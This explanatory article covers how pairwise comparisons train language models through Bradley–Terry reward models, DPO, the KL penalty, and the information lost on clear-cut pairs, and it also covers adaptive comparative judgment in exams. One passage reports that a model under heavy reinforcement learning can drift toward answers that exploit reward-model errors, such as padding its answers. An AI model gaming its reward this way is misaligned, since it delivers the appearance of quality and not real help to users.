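# Pairwise comparisons lose information when one answer is clearly better

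## How pairwise comparisons train a model

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two things is better. AI developers collect many such judgments, usually about two answers to the same prompt, and train language models to write more answers like the winners. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. The person or AI system that makes the judgment is called the rater, and a rater that is a language model is called a judge.

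Suppose somebody asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A recommends bleach and a hot wash, which would ruin the jumper. Answer B recommends blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and working in a little wool detergent. Answer C gives the same steps as B and adds a warning to test the detergent on an inside seam first. Suppose also that a hundred raters compare each pair, and that B beats A by 98 votes to 2, C beats A by 99 to 1, and C beats B by 60 to 40. The pairs A and B and A and C are clear-cut, meaning that the same answer would win almost every comparison. The pair B and C is much closer to a near-tie, in which each answer would win about half the time.

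Developers rarely pay for a hundred votes on one pair. The training data usually contain a single verdict per pair, so they record "B beat A" and "C beat B" in the same way.

### Why raters compare instead of scoring

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a scientific basis for paired comparison in 1927, and in 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that AI developers now use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to modern neural networks. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. On the robot tasks, 700 of these comparisons trained the system nearly as well as the true reward did.

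Researchers asked raters to compare answers because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can say with confidence which of two answers is more accurate.

Comparisons can give more accurate estimates than scores, even though two scores also show which item is rated higher and seem to contain more information. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), experiments show that people make different kinds of errors when they score than when they compare. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), the noise in a single judgment was often significantly higher for scores, but comparisons gave more accurate estimates only when their own noise was low enough.

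Noise only partly explains why comparisons can work better than scores. Christiano and colleagues ran a test in which a program supplied error-free comparisons and exact scores. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards there varied so widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

Recent language-model judges show a similar pattern. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), language models estimated how particular readers would react to news posts, either by scoring each case from 1 to 7 or by comparing two cases. Pooled comparisons from five judges agreed with the human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did. When the human ratings differed by only one point, the advantage was 1.7 to 4.9 percentage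 points. Pooling accounts for some of this advantage, since comparisons by GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.5-Flash alone agreed with the human ratings up to two percentage points less often than the pooled comparisons.

### From votes to a reward model

To turn votes into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

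P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ equals one half when the gap is zero and climbs towards 1 as the gap grows. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Rewards of 0 for A, 4 for B and 4.4 for C fit the votes on the wine stain, because σ(4) is about 0.98, σ(4.4) about 0.99 and σ(0.4) about 0.60. Rewards of 10, 14 and 14.4 would fit just as well, since Zhao proves that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. A reward of 4 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with rewards for other prompts.

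All this rests on a fairly crude assumption about raters. Real verdicts also reflect fatigue, expertise, the wording of the instructions and disagreements about values. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the gap between two answers is extreme. Under that assumption, a perfect answer beats a terrible one only 95% of the time.

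A reward model extends these numbers to answers that nobody has compared. Developers usually build it from a language model, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, by adding a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. During training it scores both answers in a pair. The winner's score minus the loser's is the predicted gap, and training reduces the following loss:

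loss = −log σ(predicted gap)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's verdict. If the model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the rater's preferred answer 4 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.02, and if it scores that answer 4 points lower, the loss is 4.02. A verdict that the model already predicts with confidence therefore changes the model very little.

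The loss does not include how strongly the rater preferred one answer. Some early projects asked raters to mark that strength on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they still reduced the marks to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

### How the scores change the language model

Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a rater for every answer. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones raters compared, so with too much of this training, the language model can drift towards answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Zhao describes how this can happen with length: raters often prefer detailed answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher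 scores, and the language model pads its answers.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the price of movement. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

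This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier work. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_start for the starting model. The ideal trained model is then

π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

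The sizes of the gaps between rewards therefore matter, as well as the order of the answers. If the starting model is equally likely to write B and C, and C's reward is 0.4 higher, the ideal trained model writes C about one and a half times as often as B when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it writes C about 55 times as often. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gets the gaps wrong will still produce a different language model from the one its developers wanted.

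### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, pursues the same objective in a single step. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the trained model:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains is β times the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's. This is the answer's implicit reward, and DPO puts it straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

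loss = −log σ( β log [π(winner) / π_start(winner)] − β log [π(loser) / π_start(loser)] )

The expression in the outer brackets is again a predicted gap, now computed from the language model itself. Suppose training has made answer B ten times as probable as it was at the start and answer A a tenth as probable. With β at 0.1, the predicted gap between them is 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.3), or 0.46. At the first step, the trained model and the starting model are identical, so every predicted gap is zero, even when one answer is clearly better.

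Each DPO update raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's, with a strength proportional to σ(loser's implicit reward − winner's implicit reward). This weight starts at one half for every pair. It rises towards 1 when the loser has the higher implicit reward and falls towards 0 when the winner's is already much higher. Rafailov and colleagues found in their experiments that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate.

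Preference training was central to the recipe behind the first ChatGPT, but it is now one stage among several. In the September 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes recipes in which developers train separate specialists, largely by reinforcement learning, and then merge them into one model. Kimi K3 combines nine. Developers still rely heavily on comparisons to train style and other qualities that no program can check. AI raters now supply many of the verdicts. Academic studies find that AI verdicts train models about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

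### Three meanings of "gap"

Researchers who disagree about large and small gaps are often measuring different kinds of gap. The true gap is the difference in quality between two answers, on the reward scale, and nobody observes it directly. The predicted gap is the difference between the rewards that a model, usually the one in training, currently assigns to the two answers. The scored gap is the difference between the ratings raters gave the two answers.

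*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair from a public data set on which all three differ. The prompt contains a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and says to reply "No answer" if the question is unanswerable. The summary does not give the name. One answer was "Impis", and the other correctly declined.

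The rater here was an existing reward model, ArmoRM. On the paper's rescaled figures, it scored the wrong answer, "Impis", at 11.2 and the correct answer at 5.0, a scored gap of 6.2 in favour of the wrong answer. Gemma-2-9b-it, the language model to be trained, favoured the correct answer by a predicted gap of 5.5. The true gap also favours the correct answer, but its size can't be determined from either figure.

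Even the 5.5 depends on the measure used. Huang and colleagues used the average log probability per token (a word or part of one), multiplied by a constant. DPO's implicit reward would have been zero for both answers, because training had not begun. A developer who keeps the pairs with the largest scored gaps would train on this pair and teach the model the wrong answer. One who keeps the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps would discard it under Huang and colleagues' measure but keep it under DPO's.

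The Zulu pair is an extreme case, but different measures of the gap often disagree. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of AI-rated answers, and found that gaps from an outside reward model correlated only weakly with DPO's implicit gaps. Many pairs with a large positive gap on one measure had a strongly negative gap on the other. Implicit gaps from two language models of different sizes agreed closely, which suggests that the two kinds of reward differ systematically and not only through random noise. Outside reward models can also disagree with each other. Many of the pairs with the widest gaps under one model were ambiguous under another with a similar benchmark score. One study can therefore report that large gaps make good training data and another that small gaps do, and both can be right if they measure gaps differently.

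A near-unanimous vote shows which answer is better but gives little information about how much better it is. In response, some researchers choose close pairs for training, while others keep the clear-cut ones because their labels are more trustworthy. Others write loss functions that account for the size of the gap between answers, ask raters how much better the winner is, or have raters compare strong answers directly with each other. Researchers disagree about whether close pairs help or harm training, whether a finer ranking of the best answers improves the trained model, and whether raters can still tell strong answers apart.

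## What a one-sided comparison reveals and what it hides

Two formulas explain why B's 98 votes to 2 over A show that B is better but leave the size of the gap rather uncertain. One gives a verdict's weight in training, or how strongly it changes the model, which depends on the predicted gap. The other gives how much information a vote provides about the true gap. The formulas look alike and are easy to confuse, but the same pair can have a high value on one and a low value on the other.

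### How hard a verdict pushes on the model

Training changes the reward model in proportion to the slope of the loss. For a verdict with predicted gap d, that slope is

σ(d) − 1 = −σ(−d)

As in DPO, the weight is therefore σ(−d), the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.018 when the winner is 4 points ahead, and 0.982 when the winner is 4 points behind.

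*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining", because training concentrates on the pairs the model hasn't learned yet. Pairs with equal scores get the middle weight, and the weight keeps rising as the model gets the order more badly wrong, so the paper isn't quite right to say that pairs with similar scores get the largest weight.

So a clear-cut pair can push on a new model as hard as a near-tie does, until the model learns to predict the verdict.

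After that, the model learns the size of the gap from upsets, the occasional votes for the worse answer. At a predicted gap of 6, a vote for the better answer has a weight of 0.0025 and an upset has a weight of 0.9975, about 400 times as much. If about one vote in 400 is an upset, the effects of the two kinds of vote cancel out and the predicted gap stays at 6. The gap shrinks if upsets are more frequent and keeps growing if there are none.

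### How much a vote reveals about the true gap

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown quantity, here the true gap. Write p for the chance that the better answer wins. A small increase in the assumed gap raises the log probability of a win at the rate 1 − p, and lowers the log probability of a loss at the rate p. Fisher information is the average of the squares of these rates:

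p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The table compares the two formulas. The gap is the predicted gap in the two weight columns and the true gap in the last column.

| Gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Weight of an expected verdict | Weight of an upset | Fisher information of one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
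| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |

A vote on a pair with a gap of 6 carries about a hundredth as much information as a vote on a tied pair. After n votes on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). The 98 votes to 2 for B over A therefore give a gap of 3.9, plus or minus 0.7, and the 60 votes to 40 for C over B give a gap of 0.4, plus or minus 0.2. A developer would need about twelve times as many votes to measure the first gap as precisely as the second.

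In the bottom rows, the weight of an expected verdict nearly equals the information, which is probably why people confuse the two. But the weight changes as the model learns, while the information depends only on the answers and the raters. If a new model gives both answers in a clear-cut pair the same score, the weight is 0.5 but the information is perhaps 0.018. The model learns from the verdict which answer is better, but very little about how much better it is.

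### Two strong answers and a weak one

Suppose a weak answer has a reward of 0 and two strong answers have rewards of 6 and 7. A developer wants to find out which strong answer is better with a one-sided test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

One way is to compare each strong answer with the weak one and see which wins more often. The win rates are 99.753% and 99.909%, which differ by 0.156 percentage points. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

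votes per strong answer = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₆(1 − p₆) + p₇(1 − p₇)] / (p₇ − p₆)²

= 6.183 × 0.003377 / 0.0015616² ≈ 8,560

or about 17,000 votes for the two. Nearly all of those votes are predictable. The test rests on the expectation that one strong answer will lose about 21 times and the other about 8.

The other way is to compare the strong answers directly. Their gap is 1, so the better one wins 73.1% of the time, and the developer only has to distinguish that from 50%:

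votes = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.731 × 0.269))² / (0.731 − 0.5)² ≈ 27

Careless raters widen the difference between the two methods. If they answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the direct comparison takes about 34 votes instead of 27, but the indirect comparison through the weak answer takes about 610,000, because random mistakes far outnumber the rare upsets that reflect the true gap. A developer who fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to such votes will also underestimate large gaps. No answer can win more than 95% of the time, so the estimated gap settles at 2.9 or less, however large the true gap is.

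### Why near-ties are informative but hard to put in order

By this measure, a near-tie is the most informative pair to vote on, but it also takes the most votes to establish which answer is better. The same test needs about 616 votes if the better answer wins 55% of the time, about 150 if it wins 60%, and 7 or 8 if it wins 90%.

A one-sided comparison can show which answer is better without showing precisely how much better it is. If two pairs have true gaps of 0.2 and 6 and each gets a hundred votes, the standard error is about 0.2 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The votes measure the small gap ten times as precisely, but it is only one standard error from zero. The large gap is three standard errors from zero, so its estimate is imprecise but unlikely to put the two answers in the wrong order.

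For small gaps, the win rate exceeds one half by about a quarter of the gap. Putting that into the formula gives

votes needed ≈ 24.7 / gap²

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of votes needed to establish which answer is better. If the better answer wins 55% of votes, a developer who buys one vote per pair, as most do, will record the wrong winner for 45% of the pairs. Those votes can still be useful in bulk, because a reward model can learn a tendency shared by thousands of similar pairs. The formula also treats an even split as evidence that the two answers are equally good, though raters may have missed a real difference.

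### Why unanimous votes imply an infinite gap

If B beats A in every vote, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best estimate of the gap between them. The probability of n wins in n votes is σ(gap)ⁿ, which keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows, without reaching a maximum. Unanimous votes are common when the gap is large. With a true gap of 6, a hundred votes have a 78% chance of containing no upset.

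The same problem can affect a whole set of answers. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that finite estimates exist only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The hundred-vote results on the wine stain pass this test because A won two votes against B and one against C. The single verdicts "B beat A" and "C beat B" fail it because C never lost.

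Bong and Rinaldo also used Fisher information to work out when the test is likely to succeed. Roughly, the votes connecting even the most weakly linked group of items to the rest must together carry enough information. One-sided votes carry little information, so a set of very unequal answers needs many more votes.

In training, the infinite estimate appears as a predicted gap that keeps growing, but ever more slowly because the weight shrinks. If each step moves the gap in proportion to the weight, going from 4 to 8 takes about 50 times as many steps as getting to 4 did. A developer who stops early gets a finite gap, but its size depends on the length of training as well as the votes.

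A reward model can learn finite gaps between answers even though each answer typically appears in only one comparison, and a single vote is always unanimous. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this sparse data with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by comparing their answers. The Arena had about 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. The reward model has too little data to estimate a separate score for every answer, so it infers scores from features that many answers share. If raters prefer the cautious answer in nine similar pairs and the bold one in the tenth, the tenth verdict counts as an upset against the other nine and keeps their gaps finite. The sizes of the gaps then depend heavily on which answers the model treats as similar.

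DPO has less to stop the predicted gap between two answers from growing. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified case in which every answer appears in only one pair and the language model can adjust each answer's probability separately. They proved that the DPO loss reaches its minimum only as the predicted gap on every training pair goes to infinity. The loser's probability then falls to zero, but the winner's only has to stay above zero, so the model can move nearly all its probability to answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

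β can slow this process but does not change where it ends. Real language models share parameters across answers, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. But Fisch and colleagues argue that the case they analyze is closer to practice than it seems, because preference data usually contain only one or a few verdicts per pair and the models have billions of parameters. Loss functions with a finite target gap avoid the problem.

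### How small errors near certainty spread

Even when the estimates are finite, developers can make wrong predictions if they use one-sided comparisons to predict closer ones. Suppose strong answer S beats weak answer W 99% of the time, and strong answer T beats W 98% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of S beating T are the first divided by the second, about 2 to 1, so S should beat T 67% of the time.

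Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, used these figures to show how sensitive the inference is to small changes. If a model learns 98.01% instead of 99% for S against W, its prediction for S against T drops from 67% to 50%. If it learns 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The two models would make nearly the same predictions on the pairs that raters compared, but one would predict an even split between S and T and the other a near-certain win for S.

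The effect of a small error follows from the same p(1 − p) as before:

change in P(S beats T) / change in P(S beats W) = P(S beats T) × P(T beats S) / [P(S beats W) × P(W beats S)]

Here that is 0.221 / 0.0099, or about 22, where 0.221 is the information in a direct vote between S and T and 0.0099 is the information in a vote between S and W. So small errors do the most damage in the comparisons that give the least information about a gap.

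To test whether a trained language model behaves this way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each data set, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third, and included no comparisons between the first and the third. Fairly small changes in the data swung the trained models' preferences from near 0 to near 1. The experiment supports the general warning better than the exact formula, because some of the swings occurred where the theory did not predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli attribute this mismatch to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training.

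### What error-free comparisons leave open

Raters who never make mistakes produce no upsets, so their choices don't reveal the size of a gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a version of this for agents that act over many steps. An unlimited supply of comparisons between stretches of behaviour determines the sizes of the differences in reward if raters make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If raters make no errors, the comparisons determine only the order, so the scale of the reward always remains unknown, and in some environments much of its shape does too.

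The result depends on unlimited votes on every pair and on raters whose mistakes follow the formula exactly. With many other kinds of error, the votes would not show how much better one answer is than the other. The votes developers buy fall far short of both conditions.

An agent choosing between uncertain outcomes needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. Suppose one assistant always gives answer B about the wine stain, while another gives A half the time and C the other half. If the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 4 and 4.4, the first assistant does better, scoring 4 against an average of 2.2. If the rewards are 0, 0.4 and 4.4, the order of the answers is the same but the second assistant does better. The developer could not determine which case applies by comparing single answers, even if every comparison were error-free.

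Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because it is used to identify good ones. This is right for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the choice the same. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, widening the gaps between scores changes what the language model writes, even if the ranking is perfect.

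A theorem from September 2026 shows how far order alone can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much true reward a developer can gain from M comparisons if the trained model's KL divergence from its starting point cannot exceed K. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

and this holds for error-free raters as well as for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model. To approach the limit, the proof takes a set of answers, compares every one with every other and favours those that rank highest. Direct comparisons can therefore find excellent answers without revealing how much better they are.

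The proof assumes that the true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, but the rewards of real answers may not be. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters and supplied up to 300,000 verdicts. The formula fitted the results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%, even though each answer appeared in only one pair. On this account, if developers mainly want to find the best answers, not knowing how much better one answer is hurts them less than Skalse and colleagues' result might suggest.

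### Why guarantees worsened with the range of rewards

Theorists encountered the same loss of information when studying online training, in which raters judge new answers as the model produces them. They wanted to prove how many comparisons a developer needs to train a nearly optimal model. Until 2025, the number in every known guarantee grew exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

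Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this to the step from win rates to rewards:

error in the gap ≈ error in the win rate / p(1 − p)

An error of 0.001 in the win rate causes an error of 0.004 in the gap when the answers are nearly tied, but 0.4 when the gap is 6. For large gaps, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−gap), so the worst case multiplies the error by about e^(R_max).

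Several earlier methods made this worse by pairing the current model's answers with the starting model's. As the current model improves, it wins almost every time, so its good answers become hard to distinguish from its excellent ones.

Chen and colleagues avoided the exponential growth with SE-POPO, an algorithm that trains a model to beat a fixed opponent, then makes the trained model the new opponent and repeats. While the opponent is weak, each round raises the reward by at least a fixed amount, so the opponent is strong enough to be useful after about R_max rounds. Once the reward gap between the model's answer and the opponent's is no more than 1, the remaining shortfall in reward is at most 20 × R_max times the shortfall in win rate. The algorithm also encourages the model to try answers that might beat the opponent, rather than answers that might have a very high reward.

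The new guarantee grows as R_max⁷, which is a real theoretical advance but won't help much at ordinary reward ranges. The seventh power drops below the exponential only when R_max reaches about 22, ignoring the other factors in the guarantees. At that range, the worst answer would beat the best about once in 3.6 billion votes. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also avoids the exponential by measuring progress in win rates instead of rewards.

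A simpler experiment by Chen and colleagues is more useful in practice. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO in rounds, comparing the current model's answers either with each other or with answers from the starting model. After the second round, the two versions beat the starting model almost equally often, 86.95% and 86.83% of the time. But the version trained on comparisons between its own answers had a higher average reward, −3.35 against −4.09. The win rate against a weak opponent did not reflect most of this difference. Both measurements came from a reward model, so the experiment does not show that people would have noticed the improvement.

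### Why some near-ties also get weak updates

The weight σ(−d) is only part of what determines the size of an update. The other part is how differently the model represents the two answers. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its representation, and the final layer computes a score from that list. For the final layer,

size of update = σ(−d) × distance between the two representations

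In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed that a similar relation limits the updates to the rest of the network. They also found that, among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the updates still grew steadily with distance.

A clear-cut comparison can produce a larger update than a close one, despite its smaller weight, if the model represents its two answers as much further apart. Suppose a reward model predicts a gap of 2 between B and A and no gap between C and B. The weights are 0.12 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. But C repeats B's advice and adds one sentence, so the model may represent A and B five times as far apart as B and C. Multiplying weight by distance then gives relative update sizes of 0.6 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

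But two answers can be similar and still differ greatly in quality. Xie and colleagues give the example of two programs that look almost the same, except that one contains a logical error and doesn't work. Because the distance between their representations is small, the model gets only a weak correction even if it prefers the broken program. On the benchmark RewardBench, reasoning pairs had both the shortest representation distances and the smallest updates of any category.

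Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its representation distance, measured against a running average. In tests with two small models and 80,000 training pairs from a mixed collection, accuracy on reasoning rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for the first model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for the second. The average across all categories rose by only 1.3 and 1.7 points. Without the running average, the first model did worse than with the ordinary loss.

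Some of the extra influence of distant pairs is probably justified. In a reward model that adds up weighted features, the information a vote gives about those weights is p(1 − p) times the square of the distance between the answers' features, so comparing two answers that differ in many ways can be more informative. Xie and colleagues divide by distance, which gives up some of that information in exchange for finer distinctions. Most of the benefit appeared in reasoning, where a single wrong step can ruin an answer.

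## The case for choosing close pairs

Some researchers argue that developers should spend their budgets on pairs whose outcome is uncertain, because votes on close pairs carry the most information. Raters' time is expensive, and a developer learns very little by paying someone to confirm that blotting a wine stain is better than bleaching it. Spending computing time on a pair that the model already predicts is similarly unproductive. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

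Developers can apply this idea before raters vote, by choosing which pairs to send them, or afterwards, by choosing which labelled pairs to train on. Either way they have to guess which pairs are close.

### Matching close scripts in exams

Examiners built a working system of this kind well before language-model developers did. Between 2004 and 2010, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed adaptive comparative judgment, in which teachers compare students' work in pairs and software uses the results so far to choose the next pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial with 357 design portfolios, in which 28 raters, mostly teachers, made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of all possible comparisons.

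The software paired the portfolios at random in the first round. For the next three rounds it matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that it estimated a score for each portfolio and looked for pairs about 0.67 apart on the Bradley–Terry scale. The raters found that gap manageable. The better portfolio wins two times out of three, and each vote gives 90% as much information as a vote between two equal portfolios.

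After 17 rounds, the estimated scores had a standard deviation of about 3 and an average error of 0.67. Examiners summarise such results by their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than error. Here it was about 1 − (0.67/3)², or 0.95, which is very high for a school exam. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 teachers and examiners.

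### Why the reliability figures were too high

Simulations in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed that choosing pairs adaptively can itself inflate the reliability estimate. Even random data could produce a value above 0.8.

For example, if all the essays were equally good, every verdict would be a coin toss. The software would still pair essays that won their first few comparisons with each other. One essay in each pair has to win again, and its score would rise further because its opponent was rated highly. After several rounds, the lucky essays would have very high scores and the unlucky ones very low scores. The calculated error would also be small, because every essay would seem to have been compared with essays of about its own standard. The wide spread and small error would give a high reliability even though the essays don't differ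 in quality.

Defenders of the method objected that the simulations were unrealistic, so Bramley and a colleague collected real comparisons of 150 English essays. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) reanalysed them in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*. The published scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 when software chose the pairs adaptively and 1.77 when it chose them at random. Combining all the data, with about 31 judgments per essay, gave 1.52. Adaptive pairing had apparently spread the scores about three times as widely as it should have. The adaptive comparisons alone also gave a higher reliability than all the data together.

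The developers of the exam software responded by running their own simulations and making the pairs less close, with a recommended minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 between the portfolios in a pair. They also advised users not to trust the reliability figure before round 15 with the smaller gap, or round 12 with the larger one. Kimbell reports that Bramley accepted a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds, but still asked "is adaptivity worth it?", since random pairs give a secure result with a few more rounds.

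This remedy gives up much of the advantage of close pairs. A vote at a gap of 1.5 carries 60% of the information of a vote on a tie, and a vote at 2.5 carries only 28%. In the simulations, adaptive pairing still saved about ten rounds over random pairing when raters were good at telling the portfolios apart. When raters were inconsistent, adaptive pairing needed many more rounds to produce a trustworthy figure.

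Hamilton and Tawn would keep the close pairs and correct the estimates instead. They add imaginary votes that give each essay a total of 0.3 of a win and 0.3 of a loss, spread evenly over all the other essays. This moves extreme scores closer to the average. On the adaptively paired English essays, it reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 4.60 to 1.91, and using 0.5 instead of 0.3 reduced it to 1.43. The correction that exam researchers use most often reduced it only to 3.76.

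Hamilton and Tawn's preferred method simulates the whole assessment, including the choice of pairs, from the estimated scores. The analyst measures how far the simulation stretches the scale and subtracts that amount. In simulated exams with 100 essays and 20 rounds, this removed nearly all the bias. But the method requires the exact rule used to choose the pairs, which they did not have for the real essays.

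The dispute is mainly about how large the gaps are, so it matters more in reinforcement learning than in picking the best of several answers.

The most uncertain pair can also be a poor choice when verdicts are very noisy. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) tested several selection rules on simulated data. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes recovered the ranking best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, choosing pairs likely to separate the items' scores, relative to the remaining uncertainty, gave better rankings.

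### Choosing pairs for a reward model

An exam essay may be compared with others 15 or 20 times, but a typical answer in AI training data is compared only once, so developers have to choose pairs for what they reveal about features that answers share. Shen and colleagues do this with active reward modelling, in which a developer trains a reward model, uses it to choose the next pairs for raters, adds their verdicts to the training data and retrains the model.

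Take a reward model that adds up weighted features of each answer. For pair i, write dᵢ for the list of differences between the two answers' features and pᵢ for the chance that the first answer wins. The Fisher information about all the weights together is a matrix:

information = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

The term dᵢdᵢᵀ is a table of the products of every two differences in the list. The inverse of the whole matrix approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights. A pair therefore adds the most information when its outcome is uncertain and its answers have very different features.

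These two aims often conflict. In a model with a single feature of weight 2/3, two answers with the same amount of the feature are tied, and a vote on them carries no information about the weight. If the answers differ by 1 unit of the feature, the gap is 0.67 and the vote carries 1² × 0.224 = 0.22 units of information. If they differ by 3 units, the gap is 2 and the vote carries 3² × 0.105 = 0.94. The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time.

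When answers vary on many features, two can be tied overall and still differ greatly. For example, one might be more accurate and the other much clearer. A vote on such a pair is especially useful because it shows how raters weigh one quality against the other.

Developers also have to choose pairs in batches, and pairs that are informative individually can be repetitive together. Suppose training has just begun, so the weights on accuracy and clarity are near zero and every outcome looks uncertain. If two pairs each differ only in accuracy, by 1 unit, the matrix entries are 0.5 for accuracy and 0 for clarity. If one pair differs only by 1 unit of accuracy and the other only by 1 unit of clarity, both entries are 0.25.

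Shen and colleagues choose between batches by the determinant of the matrix, a criterion statisticians call D-optimality. In this example the determinant is the product of the two entries, so the repetitive batch scores 0 and the varied one scores 0.0625. In general, a larger determinant means a smaller range of plausible values for all the weights taken together.

The true chances of winning are unknown, so the method uses the current reward model's predictions and last-layer features. Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues estimate how much each candidate pair contributes to the determinant of the full pool and select the pairs that contribute most. Another version also counts the information from pairs that raters have already labelled.

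The experiments compared eight selection rules on two collections of prompts from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and an existing reward model judged which answer in each pair was better. The tests measured how well the newly trained reward model ranked 500 answers to each new prompt, and how good its top choice was.

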